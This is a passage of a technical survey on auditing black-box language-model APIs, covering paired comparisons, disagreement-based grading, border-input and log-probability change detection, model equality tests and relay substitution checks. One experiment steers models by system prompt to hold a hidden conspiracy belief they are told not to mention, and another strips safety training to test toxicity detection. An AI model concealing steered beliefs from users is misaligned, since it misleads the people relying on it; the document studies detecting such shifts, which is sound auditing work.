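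| System and network | Random inputs | Far from earlier inputs | Far from earlier inputs and outputs | Uncertainty plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, autoregressive | 97.92 | 98.17 | 97.90 | 98.17 |
| Tanks, recurrent | 96.67 | 96.64 | 95.50 | 97.24 |
| Ethylene, autoregressive | 92.57 | 92.88 | 92.87 | 92.96 |
| Ethylene, recurrent | 92.22 | 92.79 | 92.81 | 92.78 |
| Robot arm, autoregressive | 98.16 | 98.55 | 94.74 | 98.62 |
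| Robot arm, recurrent | 92.04 | 93.22 | 89.06 | 95.79 |

The method that combined uncertainty with distance beat random inputs in all six cases, but by less than one point in five of them. Choosing inputs far from earlier ones, without using the fitted model, worked nearly as well except on the robot arm with the recurrent network. Xie and Bemporad conclude that all their strategies improve on random inputs, but in their own figures the method in the fourth column did worse than random in four of the six cases. They also left out a method that picks the input on which several models disagree most, because it did worse than random sampling. The simulated systems did not change during the tests, so the tests provide little evidence about tracking.

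### How well the methods carry over to language models

Political scientists have combined item response theory with random steps to track the positions of legislators, who vote on different bills each year. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025) reviews several approaches. The simplest one estimates positions separately for each period. Another fits a straight line through time, and a third lets each position take a random step between periods. The paper warns that in the third approach the variances add up over time, which can make positions in later periods look too extreme.

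One correction is to multiply the previous value by a factor slightly below 1 before each step. With a starting variance of 1 and a step variance of 0.04, a factor of 0.98 keeps the variance constant, but it also pulls every estimate toward the average. That may suit legislators better than AI models, whose successive versions tend to improve.

A brief search found no study that tested time-varying item response theory or a Kalman filter for tracking a language model's ability from run to run. In the nearest experiment, Hofmann and colleagues tested training checkpoints adaptively, but they estimated each checkpoint's ability separately, with fixed item parameters. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a Kalman filter to language models, but only to describe how a model with frozen weights adapts to examples. The argument for using these methods in repeated evaluations is therefore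 by analogy, supported by arithmetic like that above.

The analogy with system identification is weak in several places. An engineer can raise a voltage slightly, or feed in random noise that varies enough to estimate any number of unknowns. Text can't be adjusted along a scale like voltage, and a small change in wording may test a different skill. A language model also has billions of parameters, while 200 pass-or-fail answers can't provide the persistent excitation needed to estimate more than 200 unknowns. The team can therefore track only a few summary abilities and has to hope that important changes show up in them.

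Real drift also varies from item to item. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how chatbots scored the same political items repeatedly in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores for presidential actions had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus. These figures include ordinary variation between runs, and the approaching elections may have increased them. A quarter of the actions moved by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points. Mistral's scores moved by an average of 1.0 point because of a change of system. A single step variance would fit neither the differences between items nor Mistral's jump.

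Even when drift follows a random walk, its speed is hard to measure. In the example, the difference between the results of two successive runs has a variance of 0.44, of which 0.40 comes from sampling noise and 0.04 from drift. If the team estimated the step variance from such differences, a year of weekly runs on one skill would leave an error of about 0.1, more than twice the true value of 0.04. Pooling ten skills would reduce the error to about 0.03, but only if all ten drift independently and at the same speed.

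## Choosing queries that compare an old version with a new one

When a provider offers the old and new versions side by side, the team can compare them directly instead of tracking one ability over time. It should ask both versions the same questions. Only the questions that one version passes and the other fails give evidence about which version is better.

### What pairing saves

Suppose both versions answer the same 400 questions.

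| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 300 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 72 |

The old version scores 80% and the new one 77%. If the team treats the scores as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, and a fall of 3 points could easily be chance. But much of that error comes from the luck of which questions are in the sample, and here both versions had the same luck. The paired standard error is

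SE = √((f − d²) / n)

where f is the share of questions whose result flipped (28 of 400, or 7%), d is the difference in accuracy and n is the number of questions. This gives 1.3 points, so the fall is 2.3 standard errors.

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test (1947). If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a new pass as a new failure. The chance of 20 or more new failures among 28 flips is then 1.8%, the same as the chance of 20 or more heads in 28 coin tosses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this test to a partly quantized copy of the open model Llama-3.1 8B. Its accuracy had fallen by only 0.79 points over several benchmarks, but a fall that large would occur by chance less than twice in 100,000 trials.

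Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% four times out of five took about 2,900 questions per run when each run drew new questions. If both versions answer the same questions and the flip rate is 7%, it takes about 600. Those 600 questions still use three weeks of the team's budget if it already has the old version's answers, and six weeks if it has to query both versions.

Pairing helps less when the versions differ more. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, the paired standard error would then be 2.0 points rather than 1.3. Answers probably flip less often between two versions of one model than between two unrelated models, but the team has to count the flips to find out.

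### When a version disagrees with itself

Some of the 28 flips may not be caused by the update. Suppose that on each of 32 of the 400 questions, both versions pass half the time, at random. About 16 of these questions will flip in any comparison, eight in each direction, even between two runs of the same version. In the example, that would leave 12 lasting failures and no lasting improvements.

McNemar's test is still valid because this noise favors neither version, but the noise makes a real difference harder to detect. The standard error is 1.3 points, with randomness in the answers contributing 1.0 point and the choice of questions 0.85 (their squares add up to the square of the total). Asking each question five times and averaging the results would reduce the standard error to 0.96 points.

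Wang found that the noise from random answers is usually larger than the paired noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question can help a lot on a fixed benchmark. For two models with accuracies near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he gives 11 points as the smallest difference that would typically be significant with separate samples and one answer per question. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

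If the team can get more questions, however, it should generally add those before repeating old ones. Asking 2,000 different questions once takes as many queries as asking 400 questions five times, but the standard error would be 0.59 points instead of 0.96. Repeats are useful mainly when good questions are scarce or when the team wants to know which questions the new version got worse at. In the example, re-asking the 20 newly failed questions would show that the new version gets about eight of them right roughly half the time.

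Free text makes the problem worse, because two answers can differ without either being wrong. Usama and Qadir (2026) found in *Where Did the Update Go?* that changing only how a server batches requests altered the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers to open-ended chat prompts. A team comparing such answers should therefore first compare the old version with itself to learn how much disagreement to expect without an update.

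### Choosing questions on which the versions will differ

If the team had known which 372 questions would not flip, it could have skipped them and reached the same verdict from the other 28. Kübler and colleagues prove that removing questions on which the versions agree leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. They therefore recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, and report that they could cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half while keeping most of the flips.

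How close the old version was to choosing another answer helps predict whether an update will change its choice. Usama and Qadir prove that if an update moves the log probability of each answer option by at most δ, it can change the model's choice only where the top two options were within 2δ of each other. Small updates therefore change answers only on near-ties. Rounding errors also change answers on near-ties, so a set of such queries contains many flips from both causes. This matters less to a team that only wants to detect whether anything changed, since it can ask the same near-tied query many times and compare how often each answer appears.

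The surest way to find disagreements is to run both versions on a large set of questions and compare their answers. This doesn't reduce the number of queries, but it can eliminate most of the grading. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two versions that give the same answer get the same grade, whatever the correct answer is. If they give different answers to fewer than 1% of questions, their accuracies cannot differ by more than 1 percentage point, so no grading is needed. Otherwise, people grade a random sample of the disagreements.

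In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this check at a tolerance of 1 point without any grading. Harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 graded answers, compared with 2,906 when graders also graded the answers on which the versions agreed. Of the 785 pairs of versions, 715 were small classifiers and 70 were fine-tuned language models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, also doing classification. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers that a judge scores, because a judge may grade two answers differently even if they mean the same thing.

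Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend selection by disagreement to free text and to any number of candidates. Their method, SELECT-LLM, looks for the best model with as few human-written reference answers as possible. It starts from the expected information gain about which model is best. Computing this exactly would require a sum over every possible reference answer, so they approximate it with the similarity between the candidates' own outputs. For each query q, a program calculates

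score(q) = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ s(fⱼ(q), fₖ(q))

where wⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best, fⱼ(q) is its answer, and s measures how similar two answers are. The program picks the query with the lowest score, so it favors queries on which the leading candidates give dissimilar answers. An annotator then supplies the reference answer, and the program raises the probability of the models whose answers were closest to it.

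They tested the rule on existing outputs from 156 models on 23 datasets, which included mathematics, summarization, translation and questions about images. On every dataset, SELECT-LLM identified the best model with fewer annotations than the strongest of five other methods. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian-English translation to 81.8% on XSum, a set of news summaries.

Stopping early was sometimes risky. On GSM8K, with enough annotations for SELECT-LLM to pick the best model in 70% of trials, the model it picked scored at least 14.4% below the best one in the worst 5% of trials. For random selection with the same number of annotations, that gap was at least 2.4%.

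With only two candidates, the rule is to annotate the questions on which the two versions' answers are least alike. An answer's similarity to itself is 1, so the score depends on the query only through the similarity between the two answers, whatever the current probabilities are. The team would still have to run every question on both versions first, so SELECT-LLM reduces the annotation needed but not the number of model queries. It also assumes that the candidates and the questions stay fixed during selection.

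To save queries, the team has to predict which ones the old and new versions will answer differently. *Select Smarter, Not More* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for prompts instead of model versions. The program chooses the few examples on which an optimizer tests each new draft of a prompt. It fits the Rasch model to the results so far, treating each prompt as a test-taker, and favors examples whose difficulty lies between the abilities of the two best prompts. If those abilities are 0 and 1, an example with difficulty 0.5 has predicted pass rates of 38% and 62%. At difficulty 3, the rates are 5% and 12%, so the example would rarely separate the two prompts.

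If the examples were chosen only this way, they might all come from one topic. Ma and colleagues therefore also reward sets that contain a similar example for each one available. They used 20 examples per round from a pool of about 200 and tested the method on 36 tasks. The resulting prompts had the highest average accuracy, 6.2% above the next-best method, and ranked first on 14 of the tasks.

This idea may only partly apply to model versions, because the Rasch model cannot represent an update that helps on some questions and hurts on others. A team that suspects such an update could spread its questions over many topics.

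### Finding out what changed

A team that knows the new version is worse will next want to know what broke. Most of what it knew about the old version may still be true, so it may not have to test the new version from scratch. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) shows how to use that knowledge to test planning agents, such as a simulated rover that drives around, takes pictures and collects rocks.

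Their description of an agent lists, for each action, the conditions that it requires and the effects that it has. For example, the old rover could collect a rock if its battery was at least half full. After an update it needs a full battery, but nobody has told the mission planners. The method, DAAISy, finds such changes in four steps:

1. Keep the old description and record a short stretch of the updated agent's behavior.
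2. Mark every entry in the description that this behavior contradicts. If the agent performs an action in a state where the old description forbids it, the listed conditions must have changed.
3. Treat the marked entries as unknown and the rest as still correct. Each unknown entry has three possible values: the action requires (or causes) a fact, requires (or causes) its opposite, or doesn't involve the fact.
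4. Ask what happens if the agent carries out a certain plan from a certain starting state, choosing queries for which the remaining values predict different results. Discard the values that predicted wrongly.

Lost abilities are harder to find than new ones, because an agent that can no longer do something does something else instead. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the agent always follow the shortest plan it can to reach its goal. If the old description allows a shorter plan than the agent's, the agent has probably lost an ability, most likely the first action where the two plans differ.

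They tested this on six standard planning problems, each with a record of only ten actions. Half of the entries had changed. The table shows the average number of queries that this method and an earlier one, which learns the whole description from scratch, needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Problem | Entries in the description | From scratch | Differential | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 | 81% |
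| Termes | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 | 77% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 | 72% |
| Satellite | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 74% |
| Miconic | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 76% |
| Gripper | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 57% |

However, the differential method never tests an entry that the recorded behavior doesn't contradict, so it can miss changes. When more than half of the entries had changed, its accuracy was at least 70% on five of the six problems, whereas the older method always reaches 100% with enough queries. Nayyar and colleagues do not establish how much drift makes it better to start again.

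The method also assumes that the agent is deterministic, that the evaluator can see the complete state of the agent's world, and that the same actions and facts exist before and after the update. Language models meet none of these conditions well. Because a model's answers can vary randomly, one contrary answer doesn't rule out an explanation, and nobody can list everything an answer depends on.

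Suppose the team's record shows that the old version passed most coding tasks, and the new version fails them. The new version may have lost skill, or it may be adding text around its code. The team can ask for the same programs with an instruction to return only code. If the new version would pass 10% of these if it had lost skill and 90% if it was adding text, each answer gives 0.53 bits, and three passes in a row put the odds at 729 to 1 for added text. A general coding test would give almost no information, because the model would fail it under either explanation.

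For classifiers, the description of the old version can be a table of errors. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested commercial services that recognized speech, sentiment and facial emotions on 36 combinations of service and dataset. Between spring 2020 and spring 2021, accuracy changed by more than 1 point in 12 of them. The accuracy of IBM's speech service on spoken digits fell by 7 points, partly because it began to transcribe "four" as "five".

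To find such shifts cheaply, they estimate the confusion matrix, which gives the share of inputs for each pair of true and predicted labels, and subtract the old version's matrix. Their algorithm, MASA, divides a labeled dataset into groups by true label and difficulty. It then sends more queries to large groups and to groups where the predictions vary. The ideal number for a group is proportional to its size times σ, where

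σ² = 1 − Σ (share of each predicted label)²

If the service is right 99% of the time on one group and picks randomly between two labels on another of equal size, the ideal split of 200 queries is 33 for the first group and 167 for the second. MASA estimates σ, the standard deviation of the answers within each group, as the answers arrive. It matched the accuracy of random sampling with at least 50% fewer queries, and sometimes 90% fewer.

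Free text has no such table of labels. For free text, the team would ideally have a model changelist, which lists the kinds of input on which the update improved or worsened the answers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) and a more recent pipeline try to find these kinds of input automatically. *BehaviorBox* compares the probabilities that two models give to the words of the same texts, then groups and labels the words in context on which the models differ. This requires access to the probabilities, which many endpoints don't provide.

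*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that compares two models using only their answers. Both models respond to 1,000 real user prompts, and another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis of the form "Model A does X more". The prompts don't target any particular behavior, so the method can find changes that the team hadn't thought of.

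If the answers to open-ended prompts vary as much as Usama and Qadir measured, 110 to 210 of the 1,000 answers would differ in substance even without an update. Some of the hypotheses will therefore describe noise, so the team should test each one on new prompts. The 2,000 queries would also take the team ten weeks.

Searching only the area that the provider says it updated would take fewer queries, but it could miss most of the changes. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned models for a particular domain or policy with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were on inputs inside the intended area. After a medical update to one model, accuracy outside medicine rose by just 1.1 points, even though 9.9% of the model's answers there had changed and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong.

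### Why the chosen questions exaggerate the difference

On the 28 questions that flipped, the old version scores 71% and the new one 29%. That gap is 43 points, while the gap on all 400 questions is 3 points. The 28 questions correctly show which version is better, but they overstate the gap because they leave out the 372 questions on which the versions score the same. Multiplying the 43-point gap by the 7% flip rate gives the 3-point gap on all 400.

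The team can make this correction only if it knows how the chosen questions relate to the rest. With Balachandran's method, it knows this because both versions answer every question, and with MASA, because it knows the size of each group. In general, the team has to weight each question by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that chance must be known and above zero for every question on which the versions might differ. The team can't make the correction if it always takes the 28 most promising questions, because the others then have no chance of selection.

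Choosing questions by the old version's results alone can make the new version look different when it isn't. Suppose the team keeps only the 320 questions that the old version passed, to watch for regressions. About 16 of these are questions that it passes only half the time. An unchanged version would fail about eight of them on the next run, so its score would fall from 100% to 97.5%. The team can avoid this by using one run to choose the questions and another to measure the old version's score.

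### When the old version is gone

Most of these methods need answers from the old version, which the provider may already have withdrawn. The 18 practitioners interviewed for *Zeno* (2023), a tool for evaluating machine-learning models, all updated their own models, but those who relied on outside services did not control when those services were updated. Their records of past performance were often fragmented or lost. One team had to change its speech-to-text provider after an update stopped the service from transcribing filler words such as "um".

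The team can still pair its results if it has stored the old version's answers. It can then send all 200 weekly queries to the new version, but only stored questions can form pairs. It can no longer search new questions for disagreements, so it has to predict which stored questions will flip, for instance from near-ties or from flips at earlier updates. It should store the full answers as well as the grades, because a changed answer can get the same grade. MASA needs only the old confusion matrix, though any error in that matrix carries over into the estimated shift.

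Storing only one answer per question also leaves random error in the old version's recorded score. With 32 coin-toss questions among 400, this error is about 0.7 points, and it shifts every later comparison with that score in the same direction. Storing five answers per question would reduce the error to about 0.3 points, but the team has to collect them before the provider withdraws the version.

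## Choosing queries that detect any change in the model

A team needs to know that the model has changed before asking whether the new version is better. Detecting a change doesn't require known correct answers or grading, so the team can choose prompts solely for how sensitive they are to changes in the model. Prompts where the model's top answers are almost equally likely work well for this, though they are a nuisance when comparing accuracy.

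### Why confident answers hide small changes

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B" because it scores "B" 5 higher than the only other likely answer. An update reduces that gap to 4.9. At temperature zero, the model answers "B" both before and after the update. At temperature 1, the chance of "B" falls from 99.33% to 99.26%, and a team would need about 225,000 answers from each version to detect the fall four times out of five.

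If two tokens are tied and the update puts one's logit 0.1 ahead of the other's, the team needs about 6,300 answers from each version to detect the change at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1 it needs about 66, because the split between the two answers moves from 50–50 to 73–27. At 0.01, the model returns the leading token almost every time after the update, and fewer than ten answers are enough.

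Outside auditors often monitor endpoints by running short-answer benchmarks with the model set to always pick the most probable token. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that this checks only whether the most probable tokens still match. The rest of the response distribution can change a lot without affecting the score.

### What happens as the temperature falls to zero

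Chauvin and colleagues worked out the theory in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It covers the first token of an answer and small changes in the weights. How easily an evaluator can detect such a change depends on two things: how strongly the prompt passes the change through to the tokens' scores, and how much random sampling obscures the result. The two combine into a signal-to-noise ratio, which alone determines how often the best possible test will miss the change, given the size of the change, the number of samples and the false-alarm rate. With two candidate tokens, the squared ratio is

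SNR² = g²p(1 − p) / T²

Here g is how much the change in weights shifts the gap between the two scores, p is the probability of the first token and T is the temperature. This has the same form as the Fisher information of a test item, with 1/T in place of the item's discrimination parameter. A lower temperature therefore makes every prompt more discriminating, but it also pushes p toward 0 or 1 unless the two tokens have equal scores. The table gives the squared ratio for g = 1.

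| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | Effectively 0 |

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this split holds for almost every direction in which the weights could change. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio also approaches zero if one token leads, but grows without limit if two or more tie for the lead. An evaluator therefore only needs to find prompts with such a tie, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, and doesn't need to know the weights or guess what the provider will change.

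With unlimited precision, two tokens would almost never have exactly equal scores. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they found to rounding and batching. They model the choice between tied tokens as a fair random draw. But at temperature zero, the choice may depend partly on how busy the server is, so the mix of answers could shift with traffic. They also found that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than their theory predicts for temperatures close to zero, perhaps because the software treats zero as a special case.

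### Finding border inputs and checking them

The method, called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), has three steps:

1. Send random one-token prompts to the model three times each at temperature zero, and keep any that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each border input 50 more times and record the answers as a reference.
3. At each later check, send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the reference.

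Three tries are a compromise. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives both within two tries half the time, and within three tries 75% of the time. A fourth try would be worthwhile only if more than three quarters of all prompts were border inputs, and the real share is much lower. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model.

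About 3,000 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned up more than 30 border inputs. At that rate, the team would need roughly 450 queries to find five and another 250 for the reference answers. Together, these would use three and a half weeks of its query budget. Each later check takes only 15 queries.

The simplest decision rule reports a change whenever a token appears among the reference answers but not the new ones, or the reverse. If k tokens are evenly tied and the model hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

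k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ is the number of reference answers and n₂ the number of new ones. With two tied tokens and 50 reference answers, the first term is negligible. With three new answers, the second is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The bound is almost exact here, because three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time. If the team used this rule on five prompts and reported any mismatch, it would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks.

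The rule almost never misses a model that now gives only one of the two answers, so nearly all its errors are false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues prove that with three answers from each version, no rule for a single prompt can bring the combined false-alarm and miss rate below 6.25% in this situation.

In their experiments, they instead measured the distance between the new and reference token shares on each prompt, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences, and averaged it over the prompts. If the reference is an even split between two tokens, three new answers from that pair give a distance of 0.17 when they divide 2–1 and 0.5 when they are identical. An unchanged model will produce three identical answers on some prompts by chance, but rarely on most of them. If the team raises an alarm only when the average over five prompts is at least 0.43, at least four of the five must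 give three identical answers, which happens by chance in 1.6% of checks.

With this threshold, if an update broke only three of the five ties, the team would miss it in 56% of checks. Still, in the experiments, sampling five prompts ten times each detected changes better than sampling a single prompt 50 times.

### How well border inputs work

Chauvin and colleagues altered the nine open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise, by amounts ranging from tiny to drastic. They scored each detection method by its ROC AUC, the probability that the method measures a larger difference between a model and its altered version than between the model and itself. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

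B3IT detected model changes with an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best method that reads only output text, a version of model equality testing, had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one example, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

A method with an AUC of 0.9 still makes many errors. If the scores of changed and unchanged models were both normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 57% of the changes. The average also mixes large changes with tiny ones, so it doesn't show how often the method would detect an update of a particular size.

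To see how common border inputs are, Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that return text only after some reasoning. Between 66% and 69% of endpoints had the five border inputs that the method uses. The search covered only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.5 per million tokens, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive models. The method could not be used on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

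In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two more changes affected a DeepSeek model at other providers, six days after Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version, so a similar swap may explain them. But replacing a whole model is a large change, and a much less sensitive test would probably have detected it too. The evidence that border inputs catch very small changes comes from the altered open models.

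### When the endpoint returns probabilities

Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These show how far ahead the leading token is, so the prompt doesn't need to produce a tie between the top tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token of output. They averaged each returned token's log probability over the samples from each of the two periods being compared. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the two periods' averages, averaged over the tokens.

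A permutation test then shows whether the difference could be noise. A program pools the samples, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the splits, the evaluator concludes that the model has changed.

Three methods were compared on 290 altered versions of five open models, with ten samples per prompt from each version. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions from MMLU had 0.878, and model equality testing had 0.670. Benchmark questions can therefore detect small changes if the evaluator sends enough of them, but the algebra set required 1,000 queries to each version, compared with ten for log-probability tracking. Sending every prompt once an hour for a year would cost $332 for the algebra questions and $0.14 for the letter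 "x", the prompt used for log-probability tracking.

The choice of prompt made little difference. Among 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest improved the AUC by only about one point over the shortest. A team can thus use almost any prompt if its endpoint returns log probabilities, but has to search for border inputs if it returns only text. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each query more expensive.

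All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, which alters the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does (about 3,000 times less in a single step, in one small model). An evaluator may need many more samples to notice that a provider has adapted a model this way.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They flagged a change only when the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. All but three of the changes affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. No provider has confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes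 regularly.

The log-probability study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, while the border-input trial found the equivalent of about 2.4. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the gap doesn't show that providers now change their models more often.

### Comparing whole answers

Model equality testing uses longer answers and works on any endpoint that returns text. Gao and colleagues take samples from two versions and ask whether answers from different versions resemble each other less than answers from the same version do. To measure similarity, they count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the versions is then

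average similarity within the old version + average similarity within the new version − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose two 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average when they come from the same version, and at 11 when they come from different versions. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 11) = 2. It would be close to 0 if the versions were identical. A permutation test or a simulation shows how large the distance could be by chance.

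The measure of similarity determines which changes the test can detect. If two answers counted as similar whenever both were right or both were wrong, the test would detect only changes in accuracy. Requiring the whole answer to match would in principle let the test detect any change, but a few samples of long text may contain no exact matches. Counting the positions where two answers match worked best in the experiments.

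Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per snippet and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model. It detected every swap between unrelated models.

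The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. This fits Usama and Qadir's finding that most changed decisions fall outside the area an update targets. A team that wants to catch any update therefore doesn't need prompts that resemble the new version's training material.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed more than a different language model would have. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later used the same test on three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 produced outputs that differed significantly from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint,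 because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent.

### Checking what a reseller serves

A relay is a service that passes customers' requests on to models run by other companies, and it can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) tests for this with five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models asked for a random number tend to pick certain numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models.

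The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official endpoint, once, and 50 from the relay at each audit. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares how often the two endpoints gave each answer and produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the endpoints were the same. The five p-values are then combined with

t = average of tan(π(0.5 − p)), combined p = 0.5 − arctan(t)/π

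The tangent is very large when p is close to 0, so one informative prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. A plain average of the five would be 0.4, which is too high to reveal the substitution.

Miao and colleagues tried every combination of 16 models as the advertised model and the substitute, for a total of 240 pairs. The test clearly separated honest service from substitution, even for most models from the same family. For the four advertised models they examined in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, only one of the 16 comparisons behind each accuracy average used the honest model, so a false-alarm rate as high as 8% would still be consistent with the 99.5% figure. The experiments also didn't include quantized or slightly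 fine-tuned copies of the advertised model, which would be harder to detect.

The test can also help identify a substitute if the auditor has reference answers from all the likely candidates. In simulations based on stored answers, five responses per prompt were enough to identify the right model 98% of the time. When the relay sent half its requests to the substitute, 50 responses per prompt gave an estimate of that share with a typical error of six percentage points.

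| Method | What the endpoint must return | New queries per check | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | The first token | 15 | One fine-tuning step (AUC 0.87) |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | 10 | One fine-tuning step |
| Model equality testing | A passage of text | About 250 | 42 fine-tuning steps, more than half the time |
| Relay test | A choice from a list | 250 | Replacement by another model |

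With 200 queries a week, the team could not complete even one round of model equality testing or the relay test. It could check five border inputs every day and have 95 queries left.

### Watching one topic or behavior

Sometimes the team wants to detect a particular kind of change, such as a new political slant. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, look for this by asking the model open questions at different times. GPT-4o wrote five questions for each topic. They use another model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then average the embeddings from each period, measure how similar the two averages are, and use a permutation test to judge the difference.

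To simulate steering, they changed the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Some of the new prompts gave the model a religious outlook. Others made it believe a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention the belief, and the test questions covered only general politics. The method was right in 95% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and topic. It missed 10 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

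These results don't show that the method can tell an ideological change from any other. The unaltered comparisons used exactly the same system prompt both times, so the experiment didn't test whether harmless edits cause false positives. Kröger and Barkett warn that even a typing error in the system prompt can trigger the test that theirs builds on. The questions focus the test on a topic, but a positive result may still reflect a change in style.

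Scoring the answers before comparing them avoids some of this ambiguity. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) scores each answer between 0 and 1 for one behavior, such as toxicity or translation quality, and compares the distributions of scores from the old and new versions. When the behavior is toxicity, a change in wording that leaves toxicity the same no longer counts as a difference between the versions.

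Their test also has a tolerance, ε, for differences too small to matter. A small neural network learns from earlier answers to tell the two versions' scores apart. Each new pair of answers multiplies the evidence for a change by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

where φ is the network's output. With ε = 0.05, an average gap of 0.03 between the outputs multiplies the evidence by about 0.98 on average, so it tends to shrink. A gap of 0.10 multiplies it by about 1.05, so it tends to grow. The team can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough without raising the false-alarm rate.

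With the tolerance at zero, Richter and colleagues tested three open models for toxicity at ten checkpoints each as they removed the models' safety training. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered checkpoints almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. However, it needed hundreds of prompts or more, while 15 queries are enough for a check with border inputs. A score for a specific property such as toxicity makes the result easier to interpret but makes the test less sensitive to changes in other behavior.

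### A detected change may not matter

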